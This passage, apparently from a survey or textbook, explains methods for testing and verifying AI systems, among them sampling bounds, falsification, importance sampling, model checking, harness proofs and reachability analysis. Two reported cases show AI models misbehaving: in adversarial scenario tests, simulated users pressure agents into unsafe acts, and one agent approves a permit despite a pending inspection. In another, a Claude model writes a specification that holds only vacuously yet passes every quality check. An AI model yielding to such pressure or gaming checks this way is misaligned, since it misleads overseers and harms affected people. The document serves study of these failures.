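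Some failures also depend on more than three settings. Any four on/off settings have 16 patterns, so 13 tests miss at least three of them. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe a medical device whose failure required four conditions at once, including that a patient had received a requested dose and that 31 days had passed.

Tests can also miss a failure by chance. If a language model makes an improper payment in 1% of runs with a particular combination of three settings, a single test of that combination has a 99% chance of missing the failure. Repeating each of the 13 tests 300 times would reduce that chance to about 5%, but would take 3,900 runs. It's also unclear whether the statistics for ordinary software apply to learned components. A vision network may fail because of a pattern across thousands of pixels, which nobody can list as a handful of settings.

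### Searching for a failure

Testers who want to find a failure, rather than estimate how common failures are, can use the results of each run to choose the next one. Researchers call this *falsification*. It works best when testers can measure how close a passing run came to a violation. For the emergency brake, a suitable score is

score = the lowest value, over all steps, of (actual distance − required distance)

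A negative score means the car came too close. If one simulated drive scores 12 metres and another 0.4 metres, both pass, but the second is the better place to look for a failure. An optimisation program can vary the car's speed, the weather and when the car ahead brakes, and keep the changes that lower the score. Testers can also score more complicated temporal-logic formulas. The score of "A and B" is the lower of the two scores, and the score of "A or B" is the higher.

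The optimiser may get stuck. It may reach a score of 2 metres in a drive behind a lorry, where no small change lowers the score further. The failure may instead involve a motorcycle in the rain, for which the radar has no guarantee. Starting the search from many different scenarios helps but can still miss the failure.

The invoice agent either pays without approval or it doesn't, and that yes-or-no result doesn't show how close a test came to failure. Testers need a substitute score, such as how many steps towards an improper payment the agent completed, or how often it pays without approval when they repeat the same scenario. The probability that the language model assigns to the payment call would be more informative, if its provider discloses it. A poor substitute can misdirect the search for failures.

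### Making failures common, then correcting for it

A search that deliberately creates dangerous situations finds more failures than ordinary use would, so the share of failed runs is no longer an estimate of the real failure rate. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ fᵢ · p(runᵢ) / q(runᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(runᵢ) is the probability of that run in real use, and q(runᵢ) is its probability in the tests. If a run is a thousand times more likely in the tests than in real use, its result is weighted by 1/1000.

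Suppose that in real traffic, the car ahead brakes hard on snow in one drive out of 10,000, and testers make this happen in half of 1,000 simulated drives. Each of those 500 drives has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the brake fails in 50 of them, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one failure per 100,000 drives. Ordinary sampling would need about five million drives to produce 50 failures.

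The other 500 drives have a weight of about 2 each, so a single failure among them would add 0.002 to the estimate and make it about 200 times as high. If none of them fails, then by the rule of three, the failure rate in ordinary conditions could still be as high as 0.6%, far above one in 100,000. The tests therefore give a precise estimate for one kind of failure and only a loose bound on the rest.

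The correction also requires the tests to include every kind of run that could fail. If q is zero for some of them, their failures never enter the estimate. Partial gaps can also make the estimate less accurate. Pomalapally and colleagues reused simulated drives through single stretches of road to estimate results for longer routes, weighting each drive by how likely its starting state was on the longer route. Most of their estimates were close to those from direct simulation, but one differed by 11.6 percentage points. They attribute this to poor overlap between the states in which cars left one stretch and the starting states in tests of the next.

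### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. It treats the search as a Markov decision process in which the tester is the agent being trained and the state is that of the simulation. At each step, the tester chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a sudden manoeuvre by another vehicle, and the system under test responds.

The tester's reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A run that ends without a failure also receives a large penalty, which grows with its distance from a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely. For example, a collision might result from a single sensor error with a probability of one in a billion, or from three mild errors in a row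 with a probability of 1% each. The combined probability of the mild errors is one in a million, so the run with those errors receives a higher total reward, and engineers have more reason to fix that failure first.

Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and applied it to a prototype of a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. The method found more near-collisions than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more probable. It needs a simulator whose random events it can control, but not access to the system's internal state.

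Finding a likely failure does not give the system's overall failure rate, because a thousand failures that are each less likely may together be more probable. The ranking of failures also depends on how accurately engineers estimate the probabilities of the disturbances. If they treat sensor errors as independent when snow causes several at once, the method will underestimate the probability of failures that involve several sensor errors.

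### Dense reinforcement learning for vehicle tests

Training a tester in this way is difficult in traffic because most driving is uneventful. A program that learns from whole drives gets little information about which manoeuvres lead to crashes. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and connected the dangerous ones to each other. The simulated cars around the test vehicle learned when to make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and drove normally the rest of the time. Importance weights corrected the results for the extra danger.

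The researchers then tested a real automated car on physical highway and urban tracks, while a simulation fed surrounding traffic into the car's software. They report that this evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. At that rate, a few thousand to a few hundred thousand miles could replace Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

That comparison is too favourable, because the result depends on a model of how people drive. The weights remove the bias that the hostile manoeuvres introduce, but they do not correct errors in the model. If the recorded traffic contains no highway patrol cars that hold back other vehicles, the simulated traffic will not contain them, and accelerating the tests will not show how the car responds to them. The method is therefore best at measuring dangers that engineers already know how to simulate.

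### Automated scenarios for language-model agents

Language models can now write test scenarios for language-model agents. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 kinds of risk, such as drifting away from the original goal or exceeding one's authority. For each kind, people wrote seven complete scenarios, GPT-5.4 wrote 100 more, and an automated filter kept 60 of those 100 for quality and variety. This produced 1,072 scenarios in total.

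In each scenario, an agent has a task and simulated tools, and GPT-5.4 plays a user who pressures the agent to do something unsafe and adapts to its responses. One agent had to review a building permit. A fire inspection was still pending in its records, but according to a summary the building had passed everything. The user first asked the agent to rely on the summary, then told it not to repeat the whole review, and finally told it to update the permit. The agent looked up the correct record on its first turn but marked the permit as complete on its third.

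Jia and colleagues tested 12 models in 25,728 such episodes, and their judge, also GPT-5.4, rated 47.1% unsafe on average. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, to several released in 2026. In half of the episodes, the instructions told the agent it was trusted to work independently. In the other half, they warned it not to exceed its permissions, which reduced unsafe behaviour for most kinds of risk. Using the same model to write, attack and judge could introduce a shared bias, so the researchers also compared its verdicts with those of other models and people.

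The 47.1% is the failure rate in scenarios built to provoke failures, so it does not estimate how often agents behave unsafely in ordinary work. Importance sampling could in principle convert one figure into the other, but this would require knowing how often each scenario, and each user message, occurs in real use. Engineers can estimate how often cars brake hard on snow, but nobody has a comparable model of everything people might write to an agent.

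The scenarios also stay fixed once the filter has selected them, and only the user's messages adapt. A fuller search would alter the scenarios that came closest to a violation and test them again. Still, the study produced thousands of counterexamples, and each is informative even if its probability is unknown. For example, developers can see from the records of the building permit episode exactly where the agent ignored what it had found.

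### What follows when no failure turns up

Suppose a company tests its invoice agent on 3,000 invoices drawn at random from its mail and finds no improper payment. If the tests were independent and the checker was reliable, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand. At 200 invoices a day, that still allows one improper payment every five days on average. The bound applies only to this version of the agent and to mail like that in the sample, which excludes invoices forged by someone who has studied the agent's weaknesses.

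Now suppose a search program tries 3,000 scenarios and also finds no failure. The rule of three does not apply, because the program chose each scenario based on earlier results. A clean result from a good search may be better evidence that the agent can resist a forger than a random sample would be, but it doesn't give a probability of failure. A bad search may show little, because it could have tried 3,000 variations of one harmless invoice.

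The company can test its search by planting faults and seeing how many it finds. For example, it might remove the approval check for one currency, or make the agent accept approval from the wrong manager. If the search finds 20 out of 20 planted faults, the rule of three suggests that it misses at most about 15% of faults like these, but the real faults may be of a different kind.

Search and sampling work well in sequence. The search finds failures, engineers repair them, and a fresh random sample then gives a bound on the repaired agent's failure rate. The company should keep the search scenarios out of that sample, because the engineers have already fixed the agent's behaviour on them and including them would make the failure rate look lower than it is.

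## When can every sequence of decisions be checked by model checking?

Tests can put an upper bound on how often the invoice agent is likely to break its rule, but they cannot show that it never does. Model checking can show that a model of the agent never breaks the rule, provided the model has few enough states. A model checker is a program that determines whether every run of a model meets a specification, or calculates the probability of a violation.

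### Covering infinitely many runs

The invoice agent may wait any number of steps for the manager, so it has infinitely many possible runs. But waiting leaves it in the same state, so all of these runs pass through the same few states. A model checker starts from the initial state and lists every state that one action can lead to, then every state that can follow those, and so on. It explores each state only once, so the search ends when no new states appear.

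To check a safety property, the program searches the list of reachable states for a bad one, such as "paid without approval". If it finds one, the path to that state is a counterexample. Otherwise, no run of any length leads to a bad state. To check that something eventually happens, the program also looks for loops, such as waiting forever, in which that thing never happens.

Checking every sequence works only if the state includes whether the manager has approved and the number of states is finite. If the state includes an unlimited count of reminders sent, every reminder creates a new state and the search never ends. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, points out that users must prevent this themselves. The emergency brake needs other methods because distance and speed vary continuously, so their values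 can't be listed.

### The worst and best cases for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent has two options while it waits: hold, or ask for approval. If it asks, one of three things happens:

- With probability 0.90, the manager approves and the agent pays properly.
- With probability 0.08, there is no answer and the agent is still waiting.
- With probability 0.02, the agent misreads the reply, records an approval that the manager never gave, and pays.

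This is a Markov decision process with no fixed policy, because it does not specify when the agent holds and when it asks. A probabilistic model checker therefore calculates the highest and lowest probabilities of a violation over all policies.

Let v be the highest probability of an improper payment, starting from the waiting state. Holding leaves v unchanged. Asking leads to a violation with probability 0.02 and back to the waiting state with probability 0.08. The worst policy takes whichever option is more dangerous:

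v = max(v, 0.08v + 0.02)

The checker starts with v = 0 and repeatedly replaces v with the value of the right-hand side. After n rounds, v is the highest probability of a violation within n steps.

| Steps | Highest probability of an improper payment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0216 |
| 3 | 0.021728 |
| 4 | 0.021738 |
| No limit | 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.021739 |

The limit comes from the policy of always asking, for which v = 0.08v + 0.02 and therefore 0.92v = 0.02. Starting the calculation from zero matters because the equation with "max" has other solutions. For example, 0.5 also solves it, because holding forever leaves the value unchanged, but 0.5 is not the probability of any event in this example.

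The lowest probability is 0, because an agent that always holds never pays. The worst and best cases differ only because the model does not specify the agent's policy. Nobody can write down a language model's policy, so the worst case is the more useful figure, since it applies to every policy the agent could have. The best case shows only that a safe policy exists, and the safe policy here, always holding, is useless to the company.

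If the company requires the agent to keep asking until it gets an answer, the two figures become equal. Out of every 92 answers, 2 lead to a false record, so every policy that is certain to get an answer has a violation probability of 0.0217. Better timing cannot reduce this probability, so the engineers have to make misreadings rarer. If the agent instead asked once and then gave up, the probability would fall only to 0.02, and 8% of invoices would go unpaid.

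The best case can also be unattainable, because the calculation lets a policy use the entire state, including facts the agent cannot observe. Volk and colleagues show this with a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. In a version where somebody secretly takes some fruit first, the best strategy wins 66.6% of games if players can see what is missing and 66.0% if they cannot. No algorithm can exactly solve every problem with hidden information, but tools can often calculate close bounds.

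All these results depend on the probabilities in the model. In the ordinary game, the best strategy wins 63% of the time with a fair die. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the win rate ranged from 43% to 80%. If the invoice agent's chance of a false record could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, with the chance of no answer still at 8%, the worst case would rise to 0.04/0.92, or about 4.3%.

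### Reducing the number of states

The waiting agent has only a few states, but adding components soon leads to state explosion. Model checkers can reduce the work in several ways.

One way to handle a large number of states is to describe whole sets of them at once. The short description "all states in which the agent has not paid" may cover millions of states. A *decision diagram* stores such sets as a chart of questions, drawing any repeated part only once. Storm stores the 22,469 states of the full board game in a diagram with 88 nodes. This method works well when the states follow a regular pattern but may save no space otherwise.

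Storm can also merge states that behave identically from then on, which removed 95% of the states in the game. For the invoice agent, Storm could merge two states that differ only in the supplier's telephone number if no action depends on the number.

A third method avoids exploring equivalent sequences of events. If ten agents each look up a different order, the lookups can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 sequences, which pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states. Every sequence ends in the same state, so the checker can examine just one, which has 11 states. This is valid only if the steps do not affect one another and the specification does not depend on their sequence, so the checker must not treat "approve, pay" and "pay, approve" as equivalent.

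Symmetry reduces the number of states to check when components are interchangeable. Ten identical agents with four possible states each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states. If only the number of agents in each state matters, there are 286. Agents with different permissions or memories are not interchangeable, so this reduction is often unavailable for teams of language models.

Finally, a checker can start with a rough abstraction and add detail only where needed. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), by Edmund Clarke and colleagues, introduced the best-known version of this method. Suppose a model records that an approval arrived but not which invoice it was for. The checker finds a run in which the manager approves invoice A and the agent pays invoice B. It then tries this run in the detailed model. If the run is possible there, it is a real violation. If it fails because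 the harness compares invoice numbers, the checker adds the invoice number to the abstraction and starts again. If there are infinitely many details to add, this process may never finish.

### When a proof about a smaller model carries over

A proof about an abstraction holds for the detailed model if the abstraction leaves out no relevant behaviour. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, express this as a condition on single steps. The two models must start in matching states. From any pair of matching states, each step the detailed model can take must correspond to an abstract step with the same action, a matching outside effect and a matching next state. If the abstract step obeys the rule, the detailed step must too. Applying this to one step after another shows that every detailed run has a matching abstract run, so if no abstract run breaks the rule, no detailed run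 does.

The abstraction may have extra runs that are impossible in the detailed model. These can cause false alarms, but they cannot hide a violation. However, finding a good outcome in the abstraction does not prove that it is possible in the detailed model, because it may occur only in the extra runs.

If an abstraction instead omits some real behaviour, its counterexamples can still be genuine, but a property proved for it may not hold in the real system. Checking a model in which managers always answer within a day would not show what the agent does when it is still waiting on the second day.

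### A vision network replaced by its error rates

No checker can list every image a camera might take, so *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and vision network with a table of how often the network is wrong. The paper studies Boeing's experimental system for taxiing aircraft.

The researchers divided the plane's position into five bands and its heading into three, and compared the network's estimates with the truth on 11,108 images. The results for heading were:

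| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The model uses these percentages as the probabilities that the controller receives each estimate. The model checker PRISM then calculates how likely the plane is to move more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees within a given number of steps.

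For example, suppose the plane is on the centre line but heading right. In the model, turning further right exceeds the 35-degree limit. The controller does this if it receives the estimates "on the line, heading left", or if it receives the position "left of the line" together with a heading of left or straight. The network places the plane correctly on the line 84.2% of the time and left of it 1% of the time, so the probability is

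0.842 × 0.107 + 0.01 × (0.377 + 0.107) ≈ 0.095

This figure depends on the controller as well as the network. With another controller, the same errors could be harmless.

The researchers also added a check that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong and takes another picture. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and the network was more accurate on those. With the check, the probability in the example falls to about 4.7%.

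PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. But the measured error rates are uncertain, and the analysis that calculated confidence intervals for the whole system could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same. Their model also draws a new, independent error at every step. But if low sun misleads the network in one image, it will probably do so in the next, so taking another image may not help. The model could therefore underestimate the risk of several errors in a row. It may also overstate the danger of a single error, because it has only three headings, and one wrong turn takes the plane from "right" to beyond the limit. The results are useful for comparing designs, but they don't give a reliable accident rate.

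Engineers can also do without error rates by assuming the worst case. *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, 2024) describes using such a worst-case abstraction to work out which conditions the network's output must meet for the whole system to be safe.

### A rational agent checked as a program

Some agents, called *rational* or *cognitive* agents, make decisions by explicit rules about beliefs and goals, such as "if you believe there is an obstacle, stop". In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Louise Dennis describes a tool that checks the agent's actual program, so nobody has to write a separate model of its decisions. Other components turn sensor data into simple facts such as "obstacle" or "path", which the agent treats as beliefs. This keeps the number of states manageable.

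The two facts "obstacle" and "path" give four combinations to check. If the rule for following a path has priority over the rule for stopping, the checker finds the mistake in the combination where both facts are true. According to Dennis, errors like this, where several things happen at once, are typical of what the method detects.

A larger example is a cruise control that receives four facts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The researchers wanted to prove that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that the driver is braking. When they let any combination of facts arrive at any time, the proof took 4,906 states and 32 minutes. When they assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, the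 proof took 1,677 states and about 8 minutes.

The assumptions could also hide a fault. In the original program, the software overrode a driver who accelerated when it was unsafe. When the researchers removed that override, the program no longer satisfied the property in the unrestricted environment. It still passed the check with the assumptions, because they ruled out drivers accelerating when it was unsafe. In a motorway simulation, a runtime monitor detected a driver breaking the assumptions.

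Like the Lean proof about the emergency brake, Dennis's method proves what an agent does given its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. It also requires a decision program with explicit rules, which a language model does not have.

### A trained policy explored state by state

A checker can still examine a trained policy by querying it for its action in each state. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state to a language model in words, read its chosen action, and add to the formal model only the states that this action can lead to. When no new states remain, Storm calculates the exact probability of a violation.

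One of their tests is a 4 × 4 grid of ice, where the agent has to reach a frisbee without falling through a hole. The agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in because it could reach only four squares. The frisbee is at least six moves from the start, so, like the invoice agent that always holds, Mistral 7B could never complete its task.

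These were small models that could run on an ordinary computer, so their poor results are weak evidence about current ones. The method's running time is a more lasting problem. With one small reasoning model, it took more than four hours on a grid with 17 states and timed out after five hours on a simplified stock market.

Gross and colleagues also fix the models' random seeds, so each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the agents have no memory. The exact result therefore does not apply to an agent that samples its answers or remembers earlier steps. If the invoice agent's prompt contains its whole history, almost every run leads to new prompts, and the list of states grows without end. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends model checking to neural networks with memory. It covers runs of unlimited length by using loops and conditions that stay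 true at every step, but its agents are not language models with pages of text in their input.

### A language model that may return anything

Another approach is to assume nothing about how the language model chooses. The checker treats it as an *oracle*, a component that may return any output the harness accepts, and checks whether the rule holds for every such output.

Suppose the invoice agent's harness accepts only three actions: look up an order, ask for approval, and pay. It records an approval only when the manager presses a button, and it blocks any payment without one. The checker tries every action in every state and finds no improper payment. Because the proof does not depend on the model's behaviour, it still holds if a forged invoice manipulates the model or the provider replaces the model. The button also removes the 2% of false records, which arose because the model had to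 interpret the manager's reply. If a developer now adds the tool for correcting the database, the checker finds a counterexample in which the agent marks the invoice as approved and then pays it.

Moon and Varshney applied this idea to PocketFlow, a small harness for language-model agents. They wrote a proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, instead of listing states. They proved that, whichever of four types of action the model returned, the harness would read files only inside a set folder, call only tools on an approved list, and stop after a set number of steps. Dafny checked the proof for each path through the program in under three seconds.

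This kind of proof covers only actions that pass through the harness. If the agent can run arbitrary commands, it can bypass the harness, and the proof guarantees very little. The method also cannot show that what the agent writes is true, because it checks only which actions the agent takes. Nor can it show that the agent will ever pay an approved invoice, because the possible oracles include one that never acts.

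A successful proof may also tell us nothing about how the agent behaves. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the formal specifications. In one test, the model could see the code of an agent whose actions did not fit the template for the rules. The model left part of the template blank, so a rule about recorded events was true only because the record was always empty. The specification still passed all three of the researchers' quality checks. Translation into formal languages is unreliable in general. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of descriptions into a formal planning language.

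Other work, including *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), builds the oracle into programming languages for agents. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) also treats the language model as an oracle, but its evaluation checks recorded runs from 15 invented scenarios, and the method gave the right verdict in 13. This tests how well the method recognises violations in recorded runs, rather than whether it can rule them out in all possible runs.

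### Teams of any size

A team of ten agents, each with finitely many states, has finitely many joint states, though there may be too many to list in practice. Proving that a rule holds for teams of every size is harder. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986) that no algorithm can decide this in general.

No algorithm can decide, for every system of agents, whether a property holds at all team sizes, because many simple agents can together imitate a computer, with each agent storing a small piece of its memory. A larger team can run the same program for longer. The statement "no team of any size ever finishes the program" is then true exactly when the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every program. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*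 (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) notes that the problem remains undecidable even for identical agents that pass a token with two possible values around a one-way ring.

Some restricted systems have a *cutoff*, a team size where checking all teams up to that size settles whether a rule holds for teams of every size. For example, suppose identical agents in a ring pass around a token that carries no information except permission to pay. For any two agents, adding more agents to the ring only changes how long the token takes to arrive. This delay makes no difference if the rule does not mention exact numbers of steps.

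The cutoff depends on how many agents the rule involves at once. For a rule that involves k agents, Aminof and colleagues give a cutoff of 2k for a one-way ring, and k + 1 if every agent can pass the token to every other or all passing goes through a central agent. The rule "no two agents pay at the same time" involves two agents, so it is enough to check rings of up to four agents, or teams of up to three in the other two arrangements.

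Small changes can remove the cutoff. If agents can choose which direction to send the token, the problem becomes undecidable again for networks in general. If they can also choose which direction to receive it from, the problem is undecidable even for a two-way ring and a rule about one agent at a time.

Teams of language models rarely meet these conditions. The thousand agents in the Fermat project, for example, left one another notes, and an agent's next action can depend on the contents of a note. But engineers could design part of a team, such as the procedure for handing over permission to pay, so that a cutoff applies to it. They could also set a maximum team size, which makes the question decidable again, though state explosion may still make the answer infeasible to compute.

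## Can a learned controller be proved safe inside its feedback loop?

No model checker can list every state of a system like the emergency brake, so *reachability analysis* works with ranges of values. It takes the set of all states in which the car might start, calculates a set that contains every state it could be in one step later, and repeats the calculation from each new set. If none of the sets contains a collision, no run of the model leads to one within the number of steps calculated.

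### From one input region to a feedback loop

Suppose a neural network receives a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead, and outputs a braking command between 0 and 100%. A verifier might prove that the network brakes at 80% or more whenever the distance is 10 to 11 metres and the speed is 12 to 13 metres per second. Researchers call this *open-loop* verification. It does not show that the car stops in time. A tenth of a second later the car is closer and slower, possibly outside the range the proof covers, and the network's next command depends on this new state. A *closed-loop* proof has to combine the network with the car's equations of motion and cover every step.

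*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the open-loop question is NP-hard. No known algorithm therefore answers it quickly for every network. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a neuron's input can have either sign within the region, the verifier must consider two cases, and n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually calculate bounds on the output instead of the exact set. Proofs based on these bounds are valid, but the verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement.

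### How bounds grow from step to step

In a loop, loose bounds feed into the next step. Let x be the distance to an obstacle, between 1 and 2 metres at the start. At every step, the controller moves the car forward by half the remaining distance, u = 0.5x, so the new distance is

x′ = x − u

Since x lies in [1, 2], u lies in [0.5, 1]. The simplest method treats x and u as unrelated, so it computes that x′ ranges from 1 − 1 = 0 to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. But x = 1 never occurs with u = 1. Substituting u = 0.5x gives x′ = 0.5x, so the true range is [0.5, 1]. The method's second step starts from [0, 1.5], which is already too wide, and adds a new error.

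| Step | True range | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] |

The true range halves in width at every step, while the calculated one grows by half. After ten steps, the true range is about a millimetre wide and the calculated one almost 58 metres. From the second step on, the calculated range includes negative distances, which would mean a collision, although the car never reaches the obstacle. This *over-approximation* always contains the true range, so any possible collision will appear in it, but it can prevent us from proving that a safe controller is safe.

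The remedy is to keep track of how the variables are related. Both can be written in terms of one shared unknown e between −1 and 1:

x = 1.5 + 0.5e

u = 0.75 + 0.25e

x′ = x − u = 0.75 + 0.25e

This gives exactly [0.5, 1]. A set in which several variables share unknowns in this way is called a *zonotope*. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) recommends zonotopes as a good compromise between efficiency and expressive power. Adding variables and multiplying them by constants causes no error, but ReLU neurons do. If a neuron's input z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, its output lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. The verifier can write the output as 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, where e₂ is a new unknown. This preserves most of the relation to z but also includes some values the neuron can't output for a given z.

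A verifier can also split the starting region and analyse the pieces separately. With the crude interval method, splitting [1, 2] into [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] gives a combined range of [0.25, 1.25] after one step, which halves the excess width. But halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the precision and running time of methods for calculating the range of a simulated braking car's safety margin over 20 steps. The most precise method gave a range about 90% narrower than plain intervals did, but took 149 seconds per starting region instead of 0.13.

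### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps. A *barrier certificate* covers all of them. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for the next state x′.

The system starts where B is zero or negative, and no step can take it from there to a state where B is positive. Since B is positive in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one. In the example, suppose distances below 0 or above 3 metres are unsafe. The function B(x) = x(x − 2) is zero or negative exactly when x is between 0 and 2. That range contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and halving a number in the range keeps it there, so the car never reaches an unsafe distance.

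Finding B is the hard part. Engineers can train a small neural network as a candidate for B by sampling many states and penalising the network wherever it breaks a condition. Even if the network meets the conditions at every sample, it may break them at states in between, so a solver searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and train again.

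The solver only has to bound one step of the loop, so errors do not build up over time. But it has to do this for every state where B is zero or negative, which is usually a much larger region than the starting states. Reachability analysis does not need a function like B and suits short manoeuvres such as an emergency stop. If engineers fail to find a certificate, the system may still be safe. If they find one, they can also evaluate it while the system runs, for example to decide when a backup controller should take over.

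*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 12 proposed certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The designers had merged each certificate with its controller and equations of motion into one network, so that ordinary network verifiers could check it. Three tools decided all 12, proving six and refuting six. A controller may still be safe if its certificate is refuted, because the refutation shows only that this particular function fails to prove it safe.

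A related test used *Lyapunov functions*, which decrease along every run and so show that a system settles down. Two tools resolved all 80 questions about a simulated drone, and the next best resolved nine. The test's designers replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network to make the problem easier, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

### What network verifiers can solve

Most of the competition's questions are open-loop. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions in 24 groups, with average time limits from 20 seconds to 20 minutes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 groups for the year before. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 questions, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

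One classic set of verification problems uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Some of the 186 problems originally took days to solve, and runs on others never finished. Three tools now solve all of them, taking at most about two minutes per problem.

The type of network can matter more than its size. The winner proved all 18 statements about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some concern a change to a single pixel. It proved only 123 of 200 statements about two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the designers of this group of statements had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declares statements proved would probably go undetected here. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers in other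 groups.

Even the winning tool lost points for one answer, on a group of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A verifier is a program and can have bugs, so Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

### What closed-loop tools can solve

The controllers in closed-loop tests are much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

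| Task | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 50 (5 s) | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Fly a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 50 (5 s) | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 40 (40 s) | No tool proved it in full |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 (10 s) | One tool proved it for a smaller starting region |

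In the car task, the controlled car starts at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly slows down. This is similar to the emergency braking case, except that the network receives the exact distance and speeds.

Splitting the starting region adds computation. For the quadrotor, the slower tool, CROWN-Reach, split the region into 1,024 pieces. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only when each starting range was reduced to a hundredth of its width.

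The spacecraft looked safe in simulation, but CORA's estimate of the states it could reach grew too large to prove that it was. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance. The pole task is difficult because the controller acts 50 times a second, and each action adds error to the estimate. CORA verified the task after reducing each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original region.

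Training can make a controller easier to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The verdict can also depend on small details of the model. Three tools proved that a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into its safe range. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled the same controller as acting continuously and found a violation.

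The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the returning tools proved essentially the same cases, though JuliaReach was much faster. Closed-loop proofs can currently handle about a dozen state variables and usually tens of steps.

### Loops with a camera

A camera adds another difficulty, because no equation gives the image it will produce at a given distance. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoided images by replacing perception with a table of error rates. Other researchers keep the vision network in the proof and replace only the camera, using a second network that generates an image from the state. The verifier can then calculate bounds for the whole loop, from the state to the image, the braking command and the next state.

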